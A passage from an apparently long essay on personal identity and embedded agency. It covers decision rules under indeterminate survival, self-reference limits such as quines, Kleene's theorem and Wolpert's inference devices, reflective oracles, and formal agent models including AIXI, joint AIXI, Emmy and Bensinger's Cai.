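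We could not decide between 1/2 and 1/3 by experiment. If we ran the machine a thousand times, we would get a thousand originals and two thousand copies whichever answer was right. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, makes the same point with a dying patient who has arranged for a company to scan his brain and simulate him. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor replies that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a program later, which the patient already knows. The simulated man would say that he had just woken up from his deathbed whether or not the patient had survived, so questioning him would not settle the matter.

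Müller thinks the doctor's reply leaves people without guidance when they need it. His own theory links each observer-moment to the next only through the observer's states. If the three people in Dai's case wake up in identical rooms with identical memories, they are in the same state, and the theory assigns no separate probability to being the original.

### Would you pay to survive operation 60?

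Even someone who thinks these questions are empty may have to make a decision that depends on the answers. In *Material Beings* (1990), Peter van Inwagen imagined a machine called the Cabinet. A man called Alpha goes in, a man called Omega comes out, and it is unsettled whether they are the same man. In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy* (2014), J. Robert G. Williams adds an offer from a broker. If Alpha pays $100 before he goes in, Omega will get thousands. Alpha cares only about himself, and he has to decide whether to pay.

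Alpha could calculate the expected value of paying if the Cabinet had an even chance of killing him. But he isn't missing any facts. He may know where every particle in Omega's body will be and still not know which calculation to do.

A simpler case shows how the possible rules differ. Suppose you are dying, operation 60 is the only treatment, and you care only about what happens to you. Living on is worth 100 to you, and the operation costs 50, which you would otherwise spend on enjoying your last weeks. If you refuse, you get 0. If you accept, you get 100 − 50 = 50 on the 40 per cent of precisifications on which you survive, and −50 on the rest.

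The first rule is to weight each result by its share of the precisifications:

0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × (−50) = −10

This is less than 0, so you should refuse. You should accept only if the operation costs less than 40. A second rule is to choose the act whose worst result is least bad. The worst result of accepting is −50 and the worst result of refusing is 0, so you should again refuse. The most permissive rule allows any act that is best on at least one precisification. Accepting is best if you survive and refusing is best if you don't, so you may do either.

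| Rule | Operation costs 30 | Operation costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight by share | accept (+10) | refuse (−10) |
| Guard against the worst | refuse | refuse |
| Any act that some precisification permits | either | either |

Weighting by share keeps the usual expected-utility model, with one set of probabilities and one set of values. But it has to use the shares as probabilities, although they don't measure ignorance. Robert Williams shows how this could follow from other views we might hold. Suppose Parfit is right that your concern for a future person should match your connectedness to them, and that you are connected to the person who wakes up to degree 0.4. The operation is then worth 0.4 × 100 − 50. Now suppose you also hold the common-sense view that what you care about is whether that person is you, and let C be your confidence that she is. The operation is then worth C × 100 − 50.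 The two values are equal only if C is 0.4, so to agree with both Parfit and common sense, you must be 40 per cent confident of something you know to be unsettled. But supervaluationists who hold that a sentence is true only if it is true on every precisification may say that you should have no confidence at all that you will survive.

The shares are also open to dispute. We got 40 per cent by allowing lines from 30 to 79. Someone who thinks that a person always survives the replacement of less than half of their cells might allow only lines from 50 to 79. You would then survive on 20 lines out of 30, the operation would be worth about 17, and you should accept. Your decision may therefore depend on which lines are admissible, and that is vague.

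Weighting also seems to go wrong in cases of fission. Suppose you can give up a party worth 10 to you now so that the person in Rome will get something worth 15. You are that person on half of the precisifications, so if you weight by share, the gift is worth 7.5 and you should keep the party. But you are fully connected to the person in Rome, so on Parfit's view the gift is worth 15. Robert Williams says that to match Parfit's advice, we would have to count a sentence as true if it is true on at least one precisification. You should then be certain that you will live in Rome and certain that you will live in Paris, but not believe that you will live in both. Williams accepts that the two kinds of unsettled survival may need different rules, though he doesn't commit to Parfit's view of what matters.

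Guarding against the worst needs no shares, only values that we can compare across precisifications. Robert Williams takes a version of it from the philosopher Isaac Levi, in which we use it to choose among the acts that the permissive rule allows. Ignoring the shares makes it extremely cautious. Under it, you should refuse operation 60 even if living on were worth a million, and even if you survived on 99 per cent of the precisifications. Williams objects to any policy of refusing however large the prize. If you care about a future person exactly when that person is you, and you would never give anything up for her whatever happened to her, you are behaving as though she were definitely someone else. But we supposed that this was unsettled. He suggests that Levi's rule may describe how to avoid being reckless rather than what it is rational to do.

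The permissive rule replaces the single set of probabilities and values with a separate set for each precisification, and never averages them. It gives very little guidance, since it would let you pay 50 for an operation even if you survived it on only 1 per cent of the precisifications. Robert Williams therefore prefers a version in which you choose at random, giving each option a chance equal to the share of precisifications that favour it. If you faced operation 60 many times, you would accept it 40 per cent of the time.

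If you apply the permissive rule to each decision separately, you can lose money for nothing. Suppose you have paid 50 and the hospital then offers you 25 to cancel. If you won't survive the operation, you should take the 25. So the rule allows you to pay and then cancel, which leaves you 25 worse off on every precisification than if you had refused to pay. If you choose at random both times, this will happen in 0.4 × 0.6, or 24 per cent, of cases. Robert Williams answers that your choices have to be consistent with each other. By paying, you rule out the precisifications on which paying was a mistake, and those are the ones on which you should cancel.

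Adam Elga found a harder problem. Suppose the hospital will give you something worth 1 to wait five minutes before you decide. Waiting seems harmless, because whatever you choose later, you will have 1 more than if you had chosen it now. But you know that you will then choose at random, with a 0.4 chance of accepting and a 0.6 chance of refusing. On the precisifications where you survive, waiting is worth 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 + 1 = 21, and accepting now is worth 50. On the others, waiting is worth 0.4 × (−50) + 0.6 × 0 + 1 = −19, and refusing now is worth 0. Waiting is not the best act on any precisification, so the rule forbids it.

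Robert Williams offers several replies. In the boldest, you make up your mind when you choose under indeterminacy. If you accept the operation, you come to believe that you will survive it, even though you have no grounds for the belief. He then supposes that on each precisification you expect your later choice to be the right one. Waiting is worth 51 on the precisifications where you survive and 1 on the others, so it is best on all of them. The reply fits Bernard Williams's observation that we can't imagine a pain without treating it either as ours or as someone else's. But it requires you to be certain, on each precisification, about a choice that you know you will make at random. Robert Williams presents this reply as controversial. In *Indeterminate Oughts*, a later survey of moral choices, he says that we can't yet tell which approach will turn out to be right.

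The rules also differ on how other people should make decisions about us. One of Robert Williams's examples is a patient for whom it is unsettled whether she is alive or dead. Her doctors can give her an excellent but expensive treatment, a mediocre but cheap one, or nothing. Suppose these options are worth 60, 45 and 0 if she is alive, and −40, −10 and 0 if she is dead, because the money is wasted. If she is alive on half the precisifications and dead on the other half, weighting by share gives the options values of 10, 17.5 and 0, so the doctors should choose the mediocre treatment. Under the permissive rule, they may choose the excellent treatment or nothing, but not the mediocre treatment, because it isn't the best option on any precisification.

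## Can an agent contain an exact description of itself?

In the symmetrical grid, we assumed that both Life agents knew the complete description of their world. That description covers the agents themselves, including the part of each agent that stores it, so we should check whether this is possible. Demski and Garrabrant give a reason to doubt it. They argue that an agent "can't fit inside its own head", because an agent that modelled its environment in every detail would also have to model itself in every detail, and its model of itself would be as big as the whole agent.

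### What the size argument rules out

Suppose an agent consists of four cells, each live or dead, and uses two of them to record the state of all four. The four cells have 2^4, or 16, possible states, but the two record cells have only four. Several states must therefore share a record, and the record can't show which of them the agent is in. If an agent has n cells and keeps its record in m of them, each record stands for 2^(n−m) states on average. To have a different record for every state, the agent would have to use all n cells, which would leave no room for anything else, such as a program to read the record.

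adamShimi (2020), in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*, gave the argument as a regress. A perfect model of the world would have to include a model of itself, which would have to include another, and so on without end, so no model can be exact. Imagine a map 100 cells wide on the floor of a room 1,000 cells wide, which it depicts. The map has to show itself, ten cells wide, and that smaller map has to show another, one cell wide. There is no room for the next.

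Both versions assume that a description needs a separate symbol for each thing it describes. But a short program can describe something enormous. In our earlier example, a program of 10,000 bits produces the whole history of a Life grid, and an agent in that grid has over a billion cells. The agent has room for about 100,000 copies of the program, although it could never store the whole grid cell by cell.

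If the agent stores the program in its memory, the program has to produce a grid that contains a copy of the program, which seems impossible.

### A program that prints its own text

Here is an instruction in English that does something similar:

Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write out the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows it ends up with an exact copy of the instruction. The same trick works in the programming language Python:

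```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template for the whole program in `s`. In the template, `%r` marks a gap for quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` becomes a single per cent sign. The second line fills the gap with the template itself and prints the result, which is exactly the two lines above. Programmers call such a program a quine.

There is no regress, because the template has a gap where a copy of itself would go. The program uses the template twice, once as a layout to fill in and once as the text to put in the gap. John von Neumann solved a similar problem in reproduction. If an organism reproduced by carrying a tiny copy of itself, the copy would need a tinier copy, and so on. Von Neumann designed a machine that carries a blueprint instead. It follows the blueprint to build a new machine, then puts a copy of the blueprint inside.

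In the comments on adamShimi's post, Vladimir Nesov objected that quines are a counterexample to the regress argument. He also questioned the idea that an agent must be smaller than its world. Two programs can behave identically even if one is much longer. Suppose a world's program contains a short version of the agent, while the agent thinks of itself as a longer program that behaves the same way and includes the full text of the world's program. The agent then has an exact model of its world, and its own text is longer than the world's. Nesov granted that the words "in every detail" matter to Demski and Garrabrant's argument. They matter if they mean a record of every cell, which the counting argument rules out.

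### Using your own source code

Printing its own text would be of little use to an agent. But Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that a program can do anything with its own text that it could do with a text we gave it. Let g(p, x) be any computation that takes a program's text p and some other input x. Then there is a program e such that, for every x,

e(x) = g(e, x)

We can build e in three steps. For any program q that takes two inputs, let diag(q) be the text of the program "take x, and run q on the text of q and x". Let h be the program that takes q and x and computes g(diag(q), x). Finally, let e be diag(h). Then

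```
e(x) = h(h, x)          because e is diag(h)
     = g(diag(h), x)    by the definition of h
     = g(e, x)          because diag(h) is e
```

If g counts the characters in p, then e is a program that prints its own length. If g writes p into an agent's memory and outputs the resulting Life grid, then e produces a world in which an agent has e in its memory. So our assumption about the Life agents was possible.

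An agent's source code stays the same as it runs, but its memory changes at every step, so an exact copy of the code doesn't fully record the agent's running state. If the agent receives no input, its code and starting memory determine all its later states, so in principle it can compute its state at any step by simulating itself. If it receives input, it also needs a log of that input or a model of whatever produces it. Either way, it can contain a procedure for computing its state, but by the counting argument, it can't store the full state alongside everything else in its memory.

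*A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model*, a forum post, compares such a recipe to a lazy data structure in programming. "Start at 1 and keep doubling" represents an endless list in a few words, and a computer can work out each item when it is needed. We could similarly store equations for a computer's workings and surroundings in its own starting memory. The computer would then have a model of a world much larger than itself, but it might have to act before it could finish answering a question about that world.

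In Life, we can easily estimate how much computation a prediction takes. Influence travels at most one cell per step, so the state of a cell after t steps can depend on a square of (2t + 1)² starting cells. For t = 1,000, this is about four million cells, and working forward from them takes over a billion cell updates. An agent in the grid would need many steps to compute each update, so it would probably learn what one of its own cells was doing at step 1,000 long after that step had passed. Some predictions have shortcuts. For example, we know without simulating it that a glider in empty space will be a million cells further along its diagonal after four million steps.

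### Looking at the world from inside it

A Life agent that didn't know the starting grid would have to learn the state of its world by observation. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains her. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes deterministically or randomly.

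The reasoning is easiest to follow in the classical case. As *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) explains, the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (independent ways in which she can vary) than the whole world, so there must be different states of the world in which her own state is exactly the same. Her conclusions about the world are part of her own state, so they are also the same in each.

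In the smallest example, the observer is one cell and the rest of the world is another. A measurement could make her cell match the other one, but the cells match in only two of the pair's four possible states. If her cell is live, she can't tell from the inside whether the other cell is live too or the measurement has failed. So she can't check the relation between herself and everything else. Breuer drew a similar conclusion about quantum physics, where an observer can't measure certain correlations, known as EPR correlations, between herself and an outside system.

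If an agent already knew Conway's rule and the starting grid, only one state of the world would be possible at each step, and the agent could deduce it. This would limit what the agent could learn by looking.

### An agent that does the opposite

Some questions about an agent defeat it however much room it has. Suppose an agent has to turn left or right at a junction. It carries a prediction program P, which takes the text of any agent and outputs "left" or "right". The agent then does the following:

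1. It obtains its own text e, using the recursion theorem.
2. It runs P on e.
3. If P outputs "left", it turns right, and if P outputs "right", it turns left.

The agent makes either prediction false. If P never finishes, it makes no prediction and the agent never turns. The prediction fails because the agent's action depends on it. A better self-description would not help, since the agent already has a perfect copy of its own text. A bystander with the same text could predict the turn correctly by running the agent's program, including its call to P, as long as the agent did not learn of the bystander's prediction before turning.

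Few agents are this contrary. When there are two possible actions, an agent can respond to predictions in four ways:

| How the agent behaves | Predictions that would come true |
|---|---|
| It always turns left. | "left" |
| It always turns right. | "right" |
| It does what P predicts. | either |
| It does the opposite of what P predicts. | neither |

The agent that does what P predicts has a milder problem. Either prediction would be correct, so the agent's rule for responding to predictions does not determine which way it will turn, and the outcome depends on the details of P.

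An agent that simply wants money can also go wrong by reasoning about itself. Demski and Garrabrant show this with an agent that chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent knows its own program and the program for its world, where it gets whichever note it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement such as "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". If it finds a proof that taking the $5 pays more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

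Surprisingly, the agent does find such a proof if it searches for long enough, and it takes the $5. To see why, suppose there were a proof of the statement just quoted. The agent would find it, take the $5 and get $5, so the first half of the statement would be true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and logicians count "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false. So a proof of the statement would make it true. By Löb's theorem, if we can prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, we can prove the statement itself, so there is a proof for the agent to find.

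Every step of the agent's reasoning is logically correct. Its mistake is to base its refusal of the $10 on a statement that is true only because it refuses. Learning more about itself would not correct this.

### Devices that predict and observe

The contrary agent was a program, but similar arguments apply to physical observers. Aerts (2005), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, starts from the idea that the result of an observation is itself a fact about the observer, because her state has to register it. He then uses a diagonal argument (the kind used against P) to show that some questions about an observer have a definite yes-or-no answer that she can't observe perfectly. For example, suppose she tries to observe whether the result she registers is "no". If she registers "yes", the correct result was "no", and if she registers "no", it was "yes". A larger memory wouldn't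 help, because the answer she gets wrong is only one bit.

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, found a structure common to devices that observe, predict and remember, and called anything with this structure an inference device. Let U be the set of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. In each history u, the device has a setup X(u), such as the way a scientist has programmed it, and an answer Y(u), which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. Let Γ(u) be what we want to know, such as tomorrow's weather. The device can infer Γ if, for every possible value K, there is a setup c such that

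if X(u) = c, then Y(u) = 1 when Γ(u) = K, and Y(u) = −1 otherwise

In other words, for each kind of weather, we can set up the device to answer "will it be like this?", and its answer will be right in every history where it has that setup. The definition doesn't restrict how the device works.

For every device, there is something it can't infer. Suppose a lamp is on exactly when the device's answer is "no". To infer the state of the lamp, the device needs a setup for the question "is the lamp on?", in which it answers "yes" exactly when the lamp is on. No such setup exists, because it would require Y(u) = −Y(u), and Y(u) is either 1 or −1.

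This proof doesn't require the device to contain a description of itself or run a program that obtains its own text, and the question put to the device is about a lamp. Wolpert attributes his results to the device being part of the universe it makes inferences about. The results hold whatever the laws of physics are, and would apply even to a device that could answer questions no computer can. He concludes that, in a limited sense, Pierre-Simon Laplace was wrong to claim that someone who knew enough about the present could predict the future without error.

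This limit applies only to the device whose answer controls the lamp. A bystander who knows how the lamp is wired can look at the device and work out whether the lamp is on. The information is available, and the device fails only in that its answer is wrong. To make the bystander's answer wrong as well, we would have to wire a lamp to that answer.

Wolpert's results are also relevant to UDASSA's problem of choosing a programming language. He defines a "strong" inference device, which is the counterpart of a computer that can run any program, and proves that no universe can contain more than one. He uses strong devices to define a counterpart of Kolmogorov complexity that does not depend on an arbitrary choice of machine. But this counterpart measures the difficulty of an inference task, so the two Life agents couldn't use it to decide what odds to give to being in the east.

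The definition also implies that two devices can't each infer the other's answer if their setups can be chosen independently. Suppose we set up the first to answer "is the second device's answer yes?" and the second to answer "is the first device's answer no?" The first is right only if the two answers are the same, and the second is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

### Letting chance decide

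People in the same world still have to predict one another, and they often succeed. An exact theory might allow this by making probabilistic predictions. No definite prediction of the contrary agent's turn can be correct, but "it will turn left with a probability of one half" can be. *A Self-Embedded Probabilistic Model* suggests a similar solution for a computer that tries to output the opposite of its own first output. The computer could output 0 or 1 with equal probability, which would be consistent, but it would need a method of reasoning very different from the usual one.

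In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano turned this idea into a general theory. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no ordinary program can always answer. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult it. For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, we can ask the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is greater than some number p. The oracle must answer "yes" if it is greater and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds keep its answers consistent.

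Suppose M asks the oracle whether M will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If q is the probability that the oracle answers "yes", M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. An oracle that always answered "yes" would be wrong because M would never output 1, and one that always answered "no" would be wrong because M would always output 1. But if q is one half, M outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random.

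The oracle must not reveal the probability itself. If M could determine that the predicted probability was 0.5, it could then output 1 every time, and the prediction would be wrong.

Two agents can use the oracle to reason about each other. Suppose Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin, and Ann wins if the sides match while Bob wins if they differ. Ann asks the oracle whether Bob is more likely than not to show heads, then shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Bob asks the same question about Ann and does the opposite. If Bob were more likely to show heads, Ann would always show heads, so Bob would always show tails. If he were more likely to show tails, Ann would always show tails, so Bob would always show heads. The only consistent possibility is that each shows heads half the time. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could do better by changing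 strategy alone. Fallenstein and her colleagues showed that, in general, agents who use the oracle to maximise their expected winnings play a Nash equilibrium.

They also proved that an oracle can be consistent about all such programs at once. But no computer can do everything a reflective oracle does, and in this respect the oracle is more like AIXI than Emmy. The oracle also has to choose when more than one answer would be consistent. For example, if two drivers each want to drive on the same side of the road as the other, it could consistently predict that both will drive on the left or that both will drive on the right.

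### Does the world refer to itself?

In another comment on adamShimi's post, the forum writer johnswentworth argued that a world containing these agents is not itself self-referential, even though they all have to reason about themselves. At the lowest level, he wrote, the universe is one big network of causes and effects, in which no chain of causes leads back to its own beginning. Self-reference comes in when we throw away information to get a model small enough to fit in our heads. Because our heads are in the world, a model of the world has to include a model of us, and therefore a copy of itself.

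Ismael seems to disagree with Johnswentworth, writing that any attempt to describe the universe as a totality "inevitably involves self-reference". But her claim is about attempts at description, and everyone who makes one is inside the universe. Conway's rule includes nothing about descriptions, but an agent in a Life grid may carry a pattern of cells that encodes the rule and the starting grid. That pattern describes a world that includes the pattern itself, but only because of how the agent uses it. So Johnswentworth's claim is true of the cells, and Ismael's is true of the agent's description.

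adamShimi asked whether an agent could leave itself out of its model by treating itself as a black box. Johnswentworth replied that it would still need to know how its outputs affected its later inputs, or it couldn't predict anything its actions might influence. He also wanted the model to be able to learn. If he saw a scan of his own brain, he would want to use it, and he couldn't if his model treated the inside of his head as off-limits.

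### Which self should the description cover?

Each of these results applies to something exactly specified. The recursion theorem applies to a given program text, the counting argument to a given set of cells, and Wolpert's proof to a given setup and answer. People have no given program text, and even in Life nothing separates an agent's program from its memory, since both consist of live and dead cells. Before we can apply these results to an agent, we have to choose an exact object to count as the agent.

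Whether we say an agent has failed to predict itself can depend on what we count as part of the agent. Suppose a woman writes a prediction of her next action in a notebook, reads it and does the opposite. She has failed to predict herself if the notebook is part of her. Otherwise, she has only defied a prediction that someone else could have written.

Whether a person contains a description of herself can also depend on where her boundary is drawn. Suppose her brain has been scanned, and a hard drive in her pocket holds an exact record of its state at that moment. If she ends at her skin, the record isn't in her. If the drive is part of her, she contains an exact record of her brain, but not of the whole of her, because the record leaves out the drive. So "She contains an exact record of her brain" is true on one precisification of "she" and false on the other, while "She contains a full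 record of her own state, with room to spare" is false on both.

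## How do formal models say which part of the world is the agent?

Theorists have modelled the agent as a function, a program or part of a string of symbols. These models differ in how much they omit about the agent's place in the world and in who has to find the agent in that world.

### AIXI and the box that overheats

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised reward maximiser, takes turns with its environment. It sends one action from a fixed list and gets back one percept from another fixed list. A percept is an observation together with a number, the reward. An environment is a program that gives the probability of a series of percepts once we supply the actions:

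ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ)

The double bar separates the percepts, which the environment produces, from the actions, which come from outside it. AIXI doesn't know which environment it faces, so it mixes all of them together and gives the simpler ones more weight:

ξ(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) = the sum of 2^−K(ν) × ν(e₁ … eₜ ‖ a₁ … aₜ) over every environment ν

It then looks a fixed number of turns ahead and takes the action that leads to the highest expected reward.

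Suppose there were only two environments. The left button gives a reward in the first, which takes 3 bits to describe, and the right button gives a reward in the second, which takes 5 bits. The environments have weights 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI treats the first as four times as likely and presses the left button. If no reward follows, only the second environment fits the evidence, and AIXI presses the right button from then on.

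The agent in this model is a policy, a function from histories to actions. Two machines that would always choose the same actions count as the same agent, however differently they work inside. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) describes a game in which those internal differences matter. A robot faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the robot gives off too much heat.

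Suppose two robots both crack the code, but the first calculates quickly and overheats, while the second works slowly and stays cool. The first gets nothing and the second gets ten prizes. An environment of Hutter's kind cannot distinguish them because they sent the same action. We could add "give off heat" to the list of actions, but AIXI would then evaluate doing the calculation and choosing to stay cool as if these were separate decisions.

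Soares concludes that an agent in the real world has to infer from its sensory data what sort of universe is computing it, and has to achieve its goals in that universe. Hutter's framework describes neither problem. Soares calls the first one naturalized induction. To state it as exactly as Hutter stated his own problem, we would have to say which universes contain a given algorithm, how to score the algorithm's predictions when the universe can alter the algorithm, and how much weight to give each universe. Soares reports that it has been hard even to define exactly what it means for a universe to contain an algorithm. Vanessa Kosoy later offered infra-Bayesian physicalism as a formal theory of naturalized induction.

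Whether an agent acts well also depends on what else it could have done. We can find out how AIXI's environment would respond to a different action by giving it that action as input. But in a deterministic universe, the part we label "agent" only ever does one thing, and it is unclear what we should change to make it do another.

A smaller version of AIXI can't model a world that contains it either. Soares imagines a version that considers only environments needing at most t steps of computation per turn. Running through all of them takes this agent more than t steps per turn, so any universe that contains the agent must also take more than t steps. The agent therefore assigns zero probability to every universe in which it exists.

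### A program that the world runs

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, had already put the agent inside its environment, in two stages. The first stage moves only the agent's code and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes a new version of itself, and the environment determines what the new version will be. A computer outside the environment still runs the code. Because rewards can now depend on the agent's code, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment. For any agent, there is an environment that never rewards it but rewards every other agent at every step.

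They then removed the separate computer, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. If πₜ is the agent's state at step t, the value of a history is

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = the sum, over every possible πₜ, of ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

Here ρ is a probability distribution over what the universe will do, u scores each history, and γₜ sets how much step t counts. The only choice is the initial program, π₁; the formula contains no actions. The best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits with the highest value. Orseau and Ring describe l as the number of bits that we, as programmers, are ready to write.

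In the Game of Life, π₁ could be the contents of a square of cells. If l is 100, the square is ten cells wide and there are 2^100 ways to fill it. Orseau and Ring suggest marking some pattern inside the square as the agent's "heart" and scoring one point for every step it survives. Gliders from outside the square may destroy it. The best filling is the one whose heart survives longest on average, given what the designer believes about the surrounding cells.

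This specifies the agent exactly at the start, but nothing keeps it in the square afterwards. The heart may drift from its original cells, and Orseau and Ring say the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear". They regard πₜ at later steps as a window onto whatever part of the world the score depends on, which could be the whole grid. They list "Who is the agent?" among the questions their framework allows us to ask, but don't answer it.

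They also say that only the people who write π₁ make a genuine choice, and that those people are part of the environment too. In the formula, however, ρ and u describe the designer's beliefs and wishes, and the designer compares all possible programs from outside the world. This moves the dualism from the agent to the designer. Soares objects that we must supply ρ, which already contains our beliefs about the universe, so the model does little to explain how an agent inside the universe could form such beliefs.

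Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, accept that the model seems to capture every problem of being embedded. But they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence, because they think it assumes too little.

### Predicting your own actions

Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI. A history is a string of alternating actions and percepts, a₁e₁a₂e₂ and so on. AIXI predicts the percepts and treats the actions as given. Their "joint AIXI" applies the universal distribution to the whole string, so the same programs have to explain both. To predict what will follow an action, it adds the action to the string and computes the probability of each possible next percept. It then plans as AIXI does. This model identifies the agent with the actions, which are every other symbol in a string that one program might have produced.

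People had generally assumed that this wouldn't work, but apparently nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter test it on a simple environment where each percept copies the last action. If AIXI's mixture gives this environment a weight of 1/1,000, it will always give the whole series of percepts so far a probability of at least 1/1,000, because the environment predicts them all perfectly. They prove that for some endless series of actions, the corresponding probability under the joint distribution falls towards zero. On such a series, joint AIXI would repeatedly fail to be confident that the next percept will be a copy, however many copies it had seen.

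The actions in this series must be ones that no program could generate. The universal distribution relies on a program that produces the whole string, but no program can produce the half made up of actions, even though the other half merely copies them.

Wyeth and Hutter's positive result depends on a small correction. Some programs stop producing output, so the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. For example, it might give 0.50 to a 1 and 0.01 to a 0, leaving 0.49 for there being no next symbol. The correction divides each symbol's probability by the total, 0.51, which raises the probability of a 1 to about 0.98. Wyeth and Hutter show that the corrected predictions become reliable in every deterministic, computable environment that never stops, whatever the agent does. They doubt that the same is true of environments that involve chance.

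Neither result shows how well joint AIXI would behave. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own and may never produce a series of actions that defeats it. We can't rule out that it would, though, because its policy is too hard to compute to be among the programs it considers.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further in the same direction. Their agent has beliefs about "universes", each of which gives a probability to every possible history of actions and percepts together. Averaging over the universes gives a single prediction, ρ, which has two parts:

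- the self-model, ρ(a | history), which predicts the agent's next action
- the environment model, ρ(e | history, a), which predicts the percept that will follow action a

The prisoner's dilemma between the two robots, Emmy Model 1 and Emmy Model 2, shows what this changes. The payoffs are as before: 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 to a lone defector, whose partner gets 0. Suppose Emmy Model 1 isn't certain that the other robot is her copy, and her beliefs about what will happen are as follows:

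| | The other robot cooperates | The other robot defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| She defects | 0.05 | 0.45 |

In her self-model, she has an even chance of cooperating. In her environment model, the other robot cooperates with probability 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 if she does. Cooperating therefore has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and defecting has one of 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, so she cooperates. An agent that learned only from percepts would give the other robot an even chance of cooperating whatever she did. Her expected payoff would then be 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so she would defect.

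We saw earlier that Emmy Model 1 cooperates if she counts herself as the computation that both bodies are running. Here she counts only one body's actions as her own, but she still cooperates because she treats her choice as evidence about what the other robot will do. Many decision theorists would say that she should ignore this evidence, since her choice doesn't affect the other robot. Meulemans and colleagues reply that this objection treats her choice as an intervention from outside the universe, when it is an event inside it.

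An agent that learns from its own actions can also get stuck with a false belief. If it believes that doing anything unusual would be a sign that it lives in a terrible universe, it will never do anything unusual, and so never find out that it was wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy in any environment, some starting beliefs make that policy look best.

Meulemans and colleagues also prove that the agent's predictions become accurate if its starting beliefs give some weight to the universe it is actually in. This condition is hard to meet because that universe includes the agent, whose behaviour depends on its starting beliefs, so changing the beliefs to include the universe also changes the universe. They find starting beliefs that meet the condition by using reflective oracles or a similar device of their own. No computer could run the resulting agents,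 and agents that predict each other must all share one oracle.

Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that we could build a conventional agent that behaves exactly like Emmy. We would give an ordinary planner the finished environment model, ρ(e | history, a), as its only possible environment. The planner would have no beliefs about itself, yet it would cooperate whenever Emmy did. They think the two agents still differ in what they are uncertain about, which would matter if the agents used their uncertainty to decide what to explore.

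Joint AIXI and Emmy start with a history that somebody has already divided into actions and percepts, but a Life grid contains no such history.

### Cai and the missing bridge

In *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, Bensinger asks how an agent could work out for itself how its percepts connect to the world. His example is Cai, a program that receives colours in groups of four. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Its task is to predict the next group.

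Cai supposes that it lives in a closed three-by-three grid, in which each tile is white, black or gray and affects only the tiles directly beside it. It also supposes that it is the black tile in the middle. To connect the grid to the four colours it sees, Cai has to add that they come from the tiles to the south, west, north and east, in that order, and that black looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta. Bensinger calls this kind of addition a bridge hypothesis.

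He gives two complete theories, A and B, that fit the data. Here they are step by step, with white tiles as dots, black tiles as hash signs and gray tiles as the letter g:

```
       step 1   step 2   step 3   step 4   step 5

A      . . .    . . g    . # .    . . g    . # .
       . # g    . # .    . # g    . # .    . # g
       # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #

B      . . .    . . g    . g .    g . g    . g .
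       . # g    . # .    . # g    . # .    g # g
       # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #    # # #

seen   CYYM     CYYY     CYCM     CYYY     ?
```

Theory B has the simpler physics. Where a gray tile touches a white one, they swap shades, and nothing else changes. But B's bridge needs an exception. Under B, the northern tile is gray at step 3, when Cai saw cyan, so the bridge has to add that gray tiles to the north look black. Theory A's bridge has no exceptions, but its physics has several. For instance, a white tile between a white one and a gray one turns black, which explains the cyan at step 3.

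To compare the theories, Cai has to count the bits in the bridge as well as the physics. Suppose A's physics takes 20 bits more to state than B's, and B's bridge takes 12 bits more than A's. B is then 8 bits shorter overall, and a simplicity rule like AIXI's would favour it by 256 to one (2^8). If we apply the rules once more, A predicts CYCM at step 5 and B predicts CMCM, so the next group of colours could overturn B's advantage.

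If Cai could use any bridge without penalty, it could suppose that the grid never changes and that the eastern tile looks magenta at steps 1 and 3 and yellow at steps 2 and 4. A bridge like this can fit any data to any world, and it doesn't help Cai predict step 5. Bensinger's own example is a universe consisting of a single apricot, with a separate bridge from each atom to some complex experience.

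A rule about bridges can also be too strict. If Cai insisted on the simplest possible bridge, on which whatever exists is experienced, it would conclude that the world consists only of patches of cyan, yellow and magenta, and would leave out the corner tiles, which it never sees. But both theories need the gray tile in the top right-hand corner at step 2 to explain why magenta disappears and comes back.

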